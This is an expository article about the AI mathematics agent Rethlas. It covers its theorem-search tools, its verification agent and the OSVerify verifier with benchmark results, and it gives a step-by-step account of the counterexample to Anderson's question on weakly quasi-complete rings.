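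Missing hypotheses are more dangerous because the result can look like exactly what the agent needs. Suppose a section of a paper begins "all domains in this section are one-dimensional" and then states that a Noetherian local domain is quasi-complete exactly when its completion is a domain. The statement is true under that assumption but false without it. For example, the ring Q[X,Y] localized at (X,Y) has a domain as its completion but isn't even weakly quasi-complete. The arXiv version of Matlas stored statements as written and would have lost the restriction. Unfolding should restore it if the language model detects the opening sentence.

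*Re²Math* (2026), a benchmark for theorem search, accounts for this problem by crediting a result only if its assumptions and conclusion are enough to fill a specific gap in a proof. A theorem on the right topic can still fail. Liu reports that one of Rethlas's own proofs had a gap of this sort. The agent needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, which it could not quote in full, and cited a survey it found by web search. The survey's version of the theorem did not include the assertion the proof relied on.

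A useful theorem may also be hard to find because it does not resemble the problem at all. Kurgan and colleagues tuned their engine to find a single Lean statement from a description of it. When they applied the same settings to finding the lemmas that a proof uses, recall among the first ten results fell from 0.224 to 0.165. They attribute the drop to theorems often sharing no vocabulary with the lemmas behind them. An agent can partly compensate by reformulating the problem and searching again, as Rethlas did with Anderson's question.

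Finally, the result may not be in the index. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) looked at papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because someone else had already proved the result. Twelve of the withdrawal notices identified the earlier work, and Porto searched for each of these works by name in both Matlas and TheoremSearch but found none. Most date from before 1991, which explains their absence from TheoremSearch, an index of arXiv papers, but not from Matlas, which goes back to 1826. An engine that compares statements may not respond to the name of a work even if it holds the theorem, so the test suggests that Matlas has gaps in older literature but doesn't show how large they are.

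For these reasons, an empty search does not show that a result is new. Rethlas keeps web search as a fallback, including for its verification agent, which checks citations with both Matlas and web search.

### LeanSearch

Archon, the agent that writes Lean, has its own search engine, LeanSearch. It is easy to confuse with Matlas because Dong's group built both and the test version of Matlas was on the LeanSearch website. LeanSearch covers only Mathlib, the community's library of mathematics in Lean, which has about 267,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions. Gao, Ju and colleagues introduced it in *A Semantic Search Engine for Mathlib4* for people who do not know the library's naming conventions. A user describes a theorem in ordinary language and receives the corresponding Lean declaration, a named piece of code.

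Archon uses the result to decide whether to call an existing lemma or write a new one. The kernel has checked every theorem in Mathlib, so LeanSearch may return an irrelevant theorem but not one with a faulty proof. Theorems from Matlas may have faulty proofs, but its index is more than twenty times as large and includes research that nobody has translated into Lean.

Unlike Matlas, LeanSearch has results on a shared benchmark. *LeanSearch v2* (2026) describes a test with 200 Mathlib declarations and 946 queries, in styles ranging from plain English to Lean-like code. All four engines in its comparison contain the answers to 810 of these queries. On those 810, the new version of LeanSearch had the right declaration among its first ten results 65.7% of the time, or 78.0% after a second model reordered the candidates. Kurgan and colleagues ran their own engine on the same queries and scored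 58.6% with short descriptions alone, and 77.5% after they added names and type signatures to the stored text, rewrote the queries and followed links between declarations.

Both engines use the same embedding model as Matlas, so the gains came from the stored text and the search steps around the model. Unfolding also changes the stored text, and a similar benchmark for published theorems could measure how much it helps.

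## How the verification agent checks a proof

Each time the generation agent submits a blueprint, a new verification agent reviews it, with access only to the blueprint and its references. It reads the proof step by step, looks up the cited theorems and returns a report with a summary, a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and hints for repair. According to Liu, a proof is accepted only if the report lists no critical errors and no gaps.

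### One review

Suppose the generation agent submits this short blueprint, invented for the purpose:

Theorem. If p is a prime number greater than 3, then p² − 1 is a multiple of 24.

Proof. Since p is odd, p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4, so their product p² − 1 is a multiple of 8. One of the three consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, so p² − 1 is also a multiple of 3. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, p² − 1 is a multiple of 24.

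The theorem is true, and a quick reader might accept the proof. Ju and colleagues instruct the verification agent to go through the statements in order and examine any step that was skipped or left vague in the proof. The argument about 8 is sound, but the argument about 3 is flawed because the multiple of 3 could be p itself, and then nothing follows about p − 1 or p + 1.

The agent also looks for assumptions that the proof does not seem to use, and checks whether they are redundant or an argument is missing. This proof uses only that p is odd. If it were correct, it would work for every odd number, including 9, but 9² − 1 = 80 is not a multiple of 24. The agent could still find the problem this way if it had missed the faulty sentence. It would report a gap and might suggest explaining why 3 does not divide p.

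Unused assumptions are sometimes harmless, so the agent has to judge each case separately. The theorem holds for every whole number not divisible by 2 or 3, such as 25, so p does not need to be prime. Rethlas also proved a conjecture in p-adic Hodge theory without using one of its assumptions, which turned out to be unnecessary.

Suppose the generation agent now repairs the proof with Fermat's little theorem, which for the prime 3 states that a² − 1 is a multiple of 3 whenever 3 does not divide a. The verification agent looks up the theorem to confirm that it exists. It then checks that the theorem applies here, and the theorem does apply because 3 does not divide any prime greater than 3. Finally, it compares the definitions in the source with those in the blueprint, as the generation agent should already have done. Definitions can differ between sources. For example, some authors require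 a local ring to be Noetherian and others do not.

Blueprints must quote cited theorems in full because of these checks. In the blueprint for Anderson's question, the generation agent quoted Jensen's theorem with all its conditions, then went through them for its own ring, so the verification agent could compare the two lists.

### Why the author is not the referee

Liu observes that models, like authors, accept their own proofs too readily, so asking a model to check its own work removes few errors. A model whose context already contains a long chain of reasoning towards a conclusion is likely to accept that conclusion as plausible. The verification agent starts without this reasoning and has to rely on what the blueprint proves. The disadvantage is that it has no record of earlier reviews, so it may object to a step that a previous verification agent accepted.

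Although the verification agent starts with a fresh context, it isn't fully independent of the agent that wrote the proof. In the Anderson run, GPT-5.4 powered both agents, so any mathematical misconception in the model could have affected both the proof and the check. What counts as a gap also depends on the model. The verification agent accepted the Anderson blueprint even though one of its claims, that two rings are isomorphic (the same up to renaming their elements), lacked a full proof. Most mathematicians would accept this omission, but Archon had to supply the missing steps for Lean.

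Other tests show that language models often accept invalid proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs each model accepted had reasoning errors, such as circular arguments and false claims, or structural errors, such as incomplete arguments. The benchmark also showed that a model that avoids an error in its own proofs may still miss it in someone else's.

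Checking each step separately, as Rethlas does, seems to help. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared ordinary models, which judged whole proofs, with an agent that had to justify every step. The ordinary models missed false statements in invalid proofs and rejected valid proofs for pedantic reasons. The agent found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. It stopped at unstated conventions in the other three. These 21 proofs are too few for a reliable error rate.

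The loop adds a risk of its own because it ends at the first acceptance. Suppose the generation agent keeps submitting flawed proofs, and each has a 10% chance of acceptance, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through in ten rounds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

This is only an illustration, because real drafts usually improve between rounds and reviews of similar drafts are not independent. Still, a long run gives a flawed proof more chances to pass than a single review does.

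### A wrongful acceptance

The verification agent wrongly accepted the proof, mentioned earlier, that cites a survey instead of a copyrighted book. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, had suggested the problem, which concerns algebraic groups (groups defined by polynomial equations). Rethlas proved that if two one-parameter subgroups of such a group become conjugate over a larger field, they were already conjugate over the original one.

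The proof compares two systems of roots, which are vectors that encode the structure of a group. The relative roots describe the group over the original field, and the absolute roots describe it over a larger one. Restricting an absolute root to a smaller part of the group gives either a relative root or zero, and the proof needs this restriction to match up the positive roots in the two systems. Theorem C.2.15 in *Pseudo-reductive Groups*, by Conrad, Ofer Gabber and Gopal Prasad, guarantees this.

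Rethlas required the generation agent to quote this theorem in full, but copyright prevented it from doing so. According to Ju and colleagues, copyright also prevented the agent from downloading the book. Liu reports that the agent then searched the web for the theorem by number, found a survey by Conrad and Prasad on Conrad's homepage, and cited Theorem 5.3.2(iv) of the survey instead.

This looked like a reasonable substitute because the survey's proof of that theorem refers back to C.2.15, but the survey states only part of the result. As the blueprint quotes it, the theorem identifies which vectors are roots when the group satisfies a certain condition, but does not mention positive roots or how restriction acts on them. In the invented example, a comparable mistake would be citing the fact that every prime greater than 3 is odd to justify a step that requires 3 not to divide p.

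The verification agent, running on GPT-5.4, accepted the blueprint. The survey theorem exists, and the blueprint gave its statement and source, so the citation met the formal requirements. The agent failed to notice that the quoted statement does not imply the step that relies on it. It could have noticed this from the blueprint alone.

Human experts repaired the step by citing C.2.15 directly and applying it to a suitable real vector space. The proof picks one representative from each class of conjugate subgroups using a region called the dominant chamber, which the experts said should be defined in a real vector space rather than in a lattice. They also noted that the argument works for all field extensions, although the blueprint covered only algebraic ones.

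None of these changes affected the strategy, and Liu calls the citation "one small mistake". But by Rethlas's own standard, the blueprint had a gap and the verification agent should have rejected it. Conrad, who co-wrote both the book and the survey, checked the output carefully, but few of Rethlas's proofs will have a reader who knows the sources that well. Liu advises users to obtain copyrighted books and supply them to the agent. That would remove the cause of this mistake but would not make the verification agent's checks more thorough.

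### OSVerify

In October 2026, a Stanford group that includes Liu released OSVerify, the stricter verification agent that Rethlas-OSV uses. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) divide a referee's work between two agents, one that proposes errors and one that judges them. They expect this to work because confirming an error is often easier than finding it.

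One solution in their test data illustrates the difference. The problem concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution falsely claims that every cut inside the rectangle must then run all the way across. A counterexample is a square with a horizontal cut through the middle and a vertical cut through the lower half only. The vertical cut stops at the horizontal one, and the point where they meet is a corner of just two rectangles. Once someone has pointed to the claim, a small drawing like this is enough to refute it. Expert annotators had marked the solution as valid, but Nie and colleagues re-examined the labels and changed five from valid to invalid, including this one.

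The error proposer starts with the whole solution, splits it into two consecutive parts and then splits each part again. In the standard setting, this gives up to seven pieces: the whole, two halves and four quarters. For each piece, the proposer sees the problem and the complete solution but concentrates on that piece. It lists possible errors and, for each one, gives its location, why it is an error and how it affects the proof. The proposer should miss as little as possible, so some false alarms are acceptable at this stage.

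The error validator then considers one proposed error at a time, with the problem and the full solution in view. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial, where a substantial error is one that justifies rejecting the solution. In the main tests, the validator repeated this judgment 16 times for each proposed error. OSVerify gives the solution a score equal to the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one error received:

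score = max (substantial votes for error e) / 16,

where the maximum is over all proposed errors e. It rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold. For example, if three proposed errors receive 2, 5 and 13 votes, the score is 13/16. A threshold of 12/16 leads to rejection, and one of 14/16 to acceptance. The maximum is more suitable than an average because a single substantial error invalidates a proof.

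Nie and colleagues tested their basic assumption with the model gpt-oss-120b. They measured how often it gave a higher rejection score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one. The figure was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for individual proposed errors, where the bad cases were substantial errors. Guessing would give 0.5. The higher figure for individual errors favours the design, but GPT-6 Astra labelled which errors were substantial, and some of those labels may be wrong.

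### What the benchmarks measured

Nie and colleagues evaluate a verifier by two rates:

true negative rate = probability of rejection, given an invalid solution

false negative rate = probability of rejection, given a valid solution

Valid proofs are the positive class, so the true negative rate is the share of invalid proofs that the verifier rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of valid proofs that it rejects. Rejecting every proof makes both rates 100%, and accepting every proof makes both 0%. The goal is to make the true negative rate as high as possible while keeping the false negative rate below a limit, such as 5%. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* instead uses "false negative" to mean accepting an invalid proof.

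The limit protects valid solutions, which are rare among attempts at hard problems. Within the limit, a higher true negative rate saves work for human experts. If a share p of all candidates is valid, the average number of candidates that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)),

where TNR and FNR are the two rates.

The tests used three sets of solutions. Putnam100 comes from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, Hard2Verify contains model-written solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval covers the twenty research problems of the First Proof project. The table gives the true negative rates with gpt-oss-120b when the false negative rate is at most 5%.

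| Method | Putnam100 (58 invalid, 50 valid) | Hard2Verify (163 invalid, 37 valid) | FirstProof-Eval (59 invalid, 35 valid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Voting, 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The single judge reads the whole solution once and gives a verdict. It scored 0% on FirstProof-Eval because it rejected too many valid solutions to meet the limit, so the only permitted option was to accept everything. Voting runs the same judge 16 times and rejects the solution if enough verdicts are negative.

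Suppose that one candidate in ten is valid and the false negative rate is 5%. At the FirstProof-Eval rates, experts would read about 7.1 candidates per valid one with voting, 5.0 with OSVerify and 4.6 with the trained validator, compared with 10 if they read everything. OSVerify would roughly halve the reading, but most of the candidates it passes on would still be invalid.

For the last row of the table, Nie and colleagues trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct verdict. FirstProof-Eval was not in the training data, so the improvement there suggests the validator learned something general about judging errors. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the errors it could, so further progress would have required a better proposer.

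Extra computing does not explain OSVerify's advantage over voting. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 left the voting result on FirstProof-Eval at about 36%. On Putnam100, where each method was allowed about 128,000 tokens per solution, voting reached 41.4% and OSVerify reached 86.2%.

The decimals make the numbers look more precise than they are. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid solutions, so a limit of 5% allows a verifier to reject only one of them. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections, OSVerify's result on Putnam100 fell from 70.4% to 0%, although the trained validator still reached 85.8%. They also chose each threshold using the test solutions themselves, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. In a fairer trial on Putnam100, they set the threshold with 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones.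 Voting rejected no solutions, because even a unanimous vote against one did not reach its threshold.

All these tests deliberately used weak models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, to imitate problems too hard for the verifier to solve reliably. With gpt-5-mini, OSVerify reached 60.0% on FirstProof-Eval, against 42.6% for voting. The results support the design but do not show how often OSVerify makes mistakes with a current model. The tests also did not include Rethlas's verification agent, which has its own instructions and can look up citations, unlike the single judge in the table.

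### OSVerify on research papers

With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in real papers. Nie and colleagues used it to review 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems in mathematics, and it found a nontrivial mistake in each. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after corrections. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture that twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had missed.

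Liu describes more serious errors in Q. Tang's AI-assisted manuscript on a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer presented in 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the argument. These examples show that OSVerify can detect mistakes that other AI reviewers miss. They provide little evidence about false alarms, since the accounts don't include the number of objections that experts dismissed.

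Wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances have different consequences in Rethlas than in the benchmarks. If the verification agent rejects a valid proof, the generation agent can clarify it and try again, so the mistake usually adds another round. If the verification agent accepts an invalid proof, the run ends with a false result. The instructions for OSVerify's validator, by contrast, rank a wrongful rejection as worse than a missed error. That makes sense when a rejected solution is discarded for good, but a lower threshold for rejection may suit Rethlas better.

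It is also uncertain whether OSVerify would have rejected the blueprint on algebraic groups, because that depends on the standard its users choose. For FirstProof-Eval, Nie and colleagues told the validator to treat a local mistake as minor if an author could correct it without changing the core of the proof. Replacing the survey theorem with the one from the book would probably count as such a correction. For Hard2Verify, they told it to reject a solution that lacks a nontrivial argument, even if the strategy is clear. Under that standard, the citation would probably have been a substantial error.

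## The counterexample to Anderson's question, step by step

Anderson's quotient test requires a weakly quasi-complete ring A with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. Rethlas starts from a well-known complete ring T and uses a 2006 theorem by David Jensen to obtain a smaller ring A inside T. Nobody can write A down explicitly, but its completion is T, which is easy to compute with, so the proof deduces the required properties of A from T.

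### Replacing sequences with ideals of the completion

Checking every decreasing sequence of ideals in A one by one would be hopeless, so the proof uses a criterion for domains, which are rings where the product of two nonzero elements is never zero. Let R be a Noetherian local domain and let S be its completion. Then R is weakly quasi-complete exactly when every nonzero prime ideal of S contains a nonzero element of R. Ju and colleagues call this Farley's criterion, but Farley quotes it from Anderson's 2014 chapter.

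To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that S has a nonzero ideal J whose only element in R is zero. For each n, let

Jₙ = (J + Mⁿ) ∩ R,

the set of elements of R that differ from some member of J by a member of Mⁿ. These are ideals of R, and they decrease as n grows. An element that lies in all of them is arbitrarily close to J, and in a Noetherian local ring it must then belong to J, so it is zero. The sequence therefore has zero intersection.

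But some power of m contains none of the ideals Jₙ. J has a nonzero element f, and some power Mᵏ does not contain f. Every element of S is a limit of elements of R, so for each n ≥ k some element of R differs from f by a member of Mⁿ. This element is in Jₙ but not in mᵏ. So R is not weakly quasi-complete.

The polynomial example from earlier fits this recipe. There R is Q[X,Y] localized at (X,Y), and J consists of the multiples of Y − exp(X) + 1 in the ring of power series. Since exp(X) − 1 and the truncated series pₙ(X) differ by a multiple of Xⁿ, the ideal Jₙ is (Y − pₙ(X)) + mⁿ, as in the sequence used before. The ideal J is also prime, because substituting exp(X) − 1 for Y identifies the quotient by J with the ring of power series in X, which is a domain.

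For the other direction, suppose every nonzero prime ideal of S contains a nonzero element of R. Then so does every nonzero ideal of S, because an ideal that avoids the nonzero elements of R can be enlarged to a prime ideal that also avoids them. Now take ideals A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … of R with zero intersection, and suppose that none of them lies in mᵏ. By Chevalley's argument, the ideals AₙS that they generate in the complete ring S have a nonzero intersection. This intersection is an ideal of S, so it contains a nonzero element c of R. Any element of R that lies in AₙS already lies in Aₙ, so c belongs to every Aₙ, which contradicts the assumption that the Aₙ have zero intersection.

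The generic formal fiber of R is the set of prime ideals of S that meet R only in zero. It is trivial if the zero ideal is its only member. A Noetherian local domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when its generic formal fiber is trivial.

### Domains whose completion is not a domain

The second criterion deals with the quotient of A. A Noetherian local domain is analytically irreducible if its completion is also a domain, which is not always the case. For example, the curve Y² = X² + X³ crosses itself at the origin. The polynomial Y² − X² − X³ has no factorization into polynomials of lower degree, so the ring of polynomial fractions on the curve near the origin is a domain. In the completion, however, 1 + X has a square root, the power series 1 + X/2 − X²/8 + …, and the equation of the curve becomes

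(Y − X√(1 + X)) (Y + X√(1 + X)) = 0.

Neither factor is zero, so the completion is not a domain. The two factors correspond to the two branches of the curve at the crossing.

Ju and colleagues use Anderson's result that a one-dimensional Noetherian local domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when it is analytically irreducible. They need only that weak quasi-completeness implies analytic irreducibility, which follows quickly from the construction of the ideals Jₙ. Let B be a Noetherian local domain whose completion contains nonzero elements f and g with fg = 0, and let J be the ideal of all multiples of f in the completion. If b is an element of B in J, then b = fh for some h, so bg = 0. But a nonzero element of a Noetherian local domain never becomes a zero divisor in the completion, so b must be zero. J is therefore a nonzero ideal that meets B only in zero, so B is not weakly quasi-complete.

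This half holds in every dimension, and only the converse uses the assumption that the dimension is one. If the completion of a one-dimensional domain is a domain, its only prime ideals are zero and the maximal ideal, and the maximal ideal contains nonzero elements of B.

The search is now for a Noetherian local domain A with two properties:

1. The generic formal fiber of A is trivial.
2. Some quotient of A is a domain whose completion is not a domain.

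### The ring T and its ideal Q

Rethlas chose the ring

T = Cx,y,z/(x² − yz),

which consists of the power series in x, y and z with complex coefficients, where x² and yz count as equal. A more concrete description sets x = uv, y = u² and z = v². Then x² = u²v² = yz, as required, and T becomes the ring of power series in u and v in which every term has even total degree.

Replacing each x² by yz puts every element of T in the form p(y,z) + x·q(y,z), which becomes p(u²,v²) + uv·q(u²,v²) in the new variables. The first part has only even powers of u and the second only odd ones, so they cannot cancel, and the sum is zero only if p and q are both zero. The translation therefore sends no nonzero element of T to zero, a check that Rethlas's blueprint leaves out. T is a domain because it sits inside the ring of power series in u and v, which is a domain.

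Unique factorization fails in T. A unique factorization domain (UFD) is a domain in which every nonzero element without an inverse is a product of primes in essentially one way. In T, the equation x·x = y·z gives two different factorizations of u²v². None of these factors can be factored further, because T has no elements whose lowest-degree term has degree one.

From here on, Q stands for the ideal (x,y) of T, not the rational numbers. This ideal consists of the even power series in which every term contains u. Setting u to zero maps T onto the ring of power series in v², and Q is the set of elements that become zero. T/Q is therefore a domain, so Q is prime.

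The height of a prime ideal is the number of steps in the longest chain of prime ideals that ends at it, and the dimension of a local ring is the height of its maximal ideal. The ring T has dimension two because it comes from a three-dimensional ring by imposing one equation. Since 0 ⊂ Q ⊂ M is a chain of prime ideals, Q has height one.

The most important fact about Q is that it is not principal, meaning it is not the set of multiples of a single element. If it were the set of multiples of some element w, then u² and uv would both be multiples of w. Every nonzero element of Q starts in degree two or higher, and u² and uv have degree exactly two, so w would also start in degree two. Its degree-two part would then be both a constant times u² and a constant times uv, which is impossible.

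### Jensen's theorem

Jensen's *Completions of UFDs with Semi-Local Formal Fibers* describes when a complete local ring T is the completion of a local UFD whose generic formal fiber has a chosen prime ideal P as its largest member. If P = (0), the fiber is trivial. Corollary 2.4 assumes that T has as many elements as T/M. Apart from fields and discrete valuation rings, such a UFD then exists exactly when T and P meet four further conditions. The proof needs all five conditions to hold for the T above and P = (0).

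1. *T and T/M have equally many elements.* The quotient T/M is the field of complex numbers. A power series is a countable list of complex numbers. One can encode each of them by an infinite string of digits and interleave the strings into a single one, so there are no more power series than complex numbers. Jiang and colleagues state this for all uncountable fields, which is too general, but it is true for the complex numbers. With rational coefficients, T/M would be countable and T would not, so Jensen's theorem would not apply.

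2. *T has depth at least two.* This means that M contains two elements r and s such that r is not a zero divisor in T and s is not a zero divisor in T/(r). Here r = y and s = z will do. Since T is a domain, y is not a zero divisor. If zf is a multiple of y, then v²f is divisible by u², so f itself is divisible by u². The quotient has only even-degree terms, so f is a multiple of y in T.

3. *P is not maximal and contains every associated prime of T.* An associated prime is a prime ideal made up of exactly those elements that give zero when multiplied by some fixed nonzero element. In a domain, only zero does this, so the only associated prime is (0).

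4. *P meets the prime subring only in zero.* The prime subring is the one generated by 1, in this case the integers. The zero ideal contains no nonzero integer.

5. *P contains every prime ideal J of height greater than one for which the localization of T at J has depth one.* The only prime ideal of T with height greater than one is M. Localizing at M changes nothing, because elements outside M already have inverses, and T has depth two. So no such J exists.

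Rings whose depth equals their dimension, such as T, are called Cohen–Macaulay. The published versions use this property to check the second and fifth conditions together.

Jensen's theorem therefore gives a local UFD A with completion T and a trivial generic formal fiber. Anderson's question is about Noetherian rings, and A is Noetherian because papers in this area use "local" only for Noetherian rings. For example, *Controlling the Dimensions of Formal Fibers of a Unique Factorization Domain* (2016) follows this convention and calls a ring with one maximal ideal "quasi-local" if it need not be Noetherian.

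The same paper shows how mathematicians build rings of this kind. They start with a small subring of T, essentially fractions of integers, and enlarge it step by step. The union of the resulting chain of subrings is the desired UFD. For A, the union must contain elements close to every element of T, so that its completion is all of T. It must also contain a nonzero element of every nonzero prime ideal of T. Each addition must preserve unique factorization, and the condition on the size of T/M ensures there are always enough elements to choose from. Since T has uncountably many prime ideals, the chain is too long for its members to be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The construction proves that A exists without giving a formula for its elements.

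### The quotient that fails

By the first criterion, A is weakly quasi-complete. The proof now uses Q to find a quotient of A that is not.

The ideal q = Q ∩ A of A is prime. Since Q is nonzero and the generic formal fiber of A is trivial, q is also nonzero. Any chain of prime ideals of A that ends at q lifts to a chain in T that ends at Q, so the height of q is at most that of Q. Therefore q has height one.

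In a UFD, every prime ideal of height one is principal. Any nonzero element of q is a product of primes, and since q is a prime ideal, it contains one of these factors, say a. The ideal aA, which consists of the multiples of a, is nonzero, prime and contained in q. Since q has height one, it contains no smaller nonzero prime ideal, so q = aA.

The element a also generates an ideal aT in the larger ring T, and aT lies in Q. If aT were prime, it would equal Q, because Q has height one. But Q is not principal, so aT is not prime.

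It follows that T/aT is not a domain. This ring is the completion of A/aA, since completing A and then taking the quotient by a gives the same ring as taking the quotient first and then completing. But A/aA is a domain because a is prime in A, so by the second criterion it is not weakly quasi-complete. Therefore A is weakly quasi-complete but not quasi-complete.

There is no explicit formula for a, but an example illustrates the problem in the completion. If a were x, then y and z would both be nonzero in T/xT, but their product yz = x² would be zero, so T/xT would not be an integral domain.

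The failure of quasi-completeness is also visible directly from the definition, in a sequence that Rethlas's blueprint does not write out. Let

Aₙ = (Q + Mⁿ) ∩ A.

These ideals decrease, and their intersection is Q ∩ A = aA. If A were quasi-complete, one of them would lie in aA + m², where m is now the maximal ideal of A. For n ≥ 2, however, Aₙ contains an element that differs from x by a member of Mⁿ and another that differs from y by a member of Mⁿ. If both were in aA + m², then x and y would be in aT + M². All members of M² start in degree four or higher, so uv and u² would both be constant multiples of the degree-two part of a. This is impossible, as in the proof that Q is not principal. The condition for quasi-completeness therefore fails for k = 2.

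### Why A has to be a UFD and T must not be one

The argument depends on the fact that every height-one prime ideal of A is principal, while the completion T of A has at least one height-one prime ideal that is not.

The ring T by itself would not work, because complete rings are quasi-complete. T is its own completion, so its generic formal fiber is trivial and it is weakly quasi-complete. But Q ∩ T is Q, which is not principal, so there is no element a to divide by. A completion that is a UFD, such as the ring of power series in u and v, would not work either. Every prime ideal of height one in it is principal, so aT could equal Q.

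Unique factorization in A is not enough without the trivial fiber. For example, the localized polynomial ring Q[X,Y] is a UFD but fails even the weak condition.

A trivial generic formal fiber is not enough for a counterexample either. In *On the completeness of factor rings*, Loepp and Rotthaus (2002) constructed local rings with a prescribed completion in which the quotient by every nonzero ideal is complete. Their theorem allows the generic formal fiber to be trivial, and it covers the T used here. A ring of this kind with a trivial fiber is quasi-complete by Anderson's quotient test. Two rings can therefore have the same completion and trivial fiber even though only one is a counterexample.

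Rethlas's example, which uses the equation x² = yz, is one of many possible counterexamples. Any complete local domain that satisfies Jensen's conditions for P = (0) and is not a UFD leads to one, because it has a nonprincipal prime ideal of height one, and the rest of the argument works with that ideal in place of Q. One such domain is the ring of power series in x, y, z and w with xy = zw, where the ideal (x, z) can replace Q. That ring has dimension three, so the quotient A/aA would have dimension two. Anderson's one-dimensional criterion would not cover this quotient, but the half of the criterion that holds in every dimension would.

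### How original the proof is

Given Jensen's theorem, the proof takes Jiang and colleagues about a page. The equation x² = yz is a standard textbook example of failing unique factorization, and both criteria were in Anderson's chapter. The hardest part, constructing A, is Jensen's work. Rethlas added the connection between work on quasi-complete rings and work on generic formal fibers, and the observation that a UFD whose completion is not a UFD must have a bad quotient.

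The second body of work was well developed by 2014. Raymond Heitmann determined in 1993 which complete local rings are completions of UFDs. *Semilocal Generic Formal Fibers* (2003) then characterized the completions of domains whose generic formal fiber has a prescribed finite set of maximal members. That theorem alone would not have been enough for the counterexample, because the domain it gives need not be a UFD. Jensen's paper combined the UFD requirement with control of the generic formal fiber. Later papers refined that control. For example, *Completely Controlling the Dimensions of Formal Fiber Rings at Prime Ideals* (2016) constructs UFDs with prescribed dimensions for the formal fibers at prime ideals of height one. These fibers are defined like the generic one, but for a nonzero prime ideal.

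Ju and colleagues describe Jensen's result as "very challenging to uncover without domain expertise" and not obviously related to the problem, and say that combining such results would typically take experts from different fields. Nothing in the definition of quasi-completeness suggests a link to UFDs or formal fibers, but "different fields" overstates the distance, since both groups of papers are about Noetherian local rings and their completions. Anderson's first criterion is a statement about generic formal fibers, although Farley states it without using that term. A specialist in formal fibers who saw the criterion would probably have recognised the condition and known where to look for examples. The obstacle may have been mostly a difference in vocabulary, which a search engine for theorems can overcome.

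It is also unclear how many people had tried to answer the question. Vozpópuli's *Chinese AI is no longer just answering prompts* (2026) reports that mathematicians online warned against assuming the question was hard because it was old. The article links to a discussion on MathOverflow, a website for research mathematicians, in which a user asked what the problem attributed to Anderson is, which suggests that the problem was not widely known even there.

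At least one mathematician was working on quasi-completeness with the criterion at hand around the time the list came out in 2014. The journal received Farley's solution of the companion problem, 8b, on 14 November of that year, and Farley thanks Anderson for a preprint of the chapter. The note does not mention Problem 8a, so it does not show whether Farley attempted it. Jensen's paper had appeared in 2006, so everything needed for the counterexample was already in print when the question was published.

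Independent experts have said little in public about the proof's difficulty. Jiang and colleagues thank Shiji Lyu for verifying it, which is evidence that it is correct but not that it was hard to find. ScienceBlogs' *KI findet Gegenbeispiel zu einer mathematischen Vermutung* (2026), a German blog post, calls the counterexample remarkable because a machine found it, and does not assess the mathematics. The proof seems moderately difficult. It uses no new technique and a specialist could follow it in an afternoon, but it answers a published question by a route that nobody had reported in twelve years.

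## How Rethlas found the counterexample

Rethlas took about 45 minutes to get from the statement of Anderson's question to a proof that its verification agent accepted. Ju and colleagues describe the run in five steps: a broad search, a focused search, three plans, a switch to a fourth plan, and the write-up. They don't give times for the steps, so how long Rethlas spent on plans that failed is unclear. They print Rethlas's blueprint with only the formatting changed. In the May version of their paper, they add that Rethlas ran on GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort.

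The blueprint comes from the run itself, whereas people wrote the five-step account afterwards. The blueprint is therefore the better evidence in the places where the two disagree.

### The task in the problem file

A Rethlas blueprint ends with the main theorem in the exact words of the problem file, so the published blueprint should show what the group asked. Most of that statement seems to come straight from the problem list by Cahen and colleagues, since it cites Chevalley as reference 24 and Anderson as reference 4, numbers that only make sense in a longer bibliography. It defines the two properties and gives the known facts, including Anderson's quotient test and the criterion for one-dimensional domains. The last sentence is "Prove that there exists a weakly quasi-complete ring that is not quasi-complete."

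This item on the list is an open question, so somebody replaced it with an instruction to prove one of the two possible answers. But Ju and colleagues write in the April version that they asked Rethlas to explore both possibilities. Both can be true if the group ran Rethlas twice, once with each answer as the goal, and published the run that succeeded. In that case, Rethlas found the counterexample without having to decide whether one existed.

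The problem file could also have been neutral, with the agent rewording the last sentence after choosing a side. But this would have broken the rule about exact wording, and people use "prove that" to phrase a task, not a theorem. The blueprint also cites "the problem statement itself" as its source for both of Anderson's results, so at least that part of the text was in the file.

The five-step account also suggests that the task was one-sided. The first search ends with a recipe for a counterexample, and all four plans are for building one. Rethlas does not try in any of the steps to prove that weak quasi-completeness implies quasi-completeness, or to compare the evidence for the two answers.

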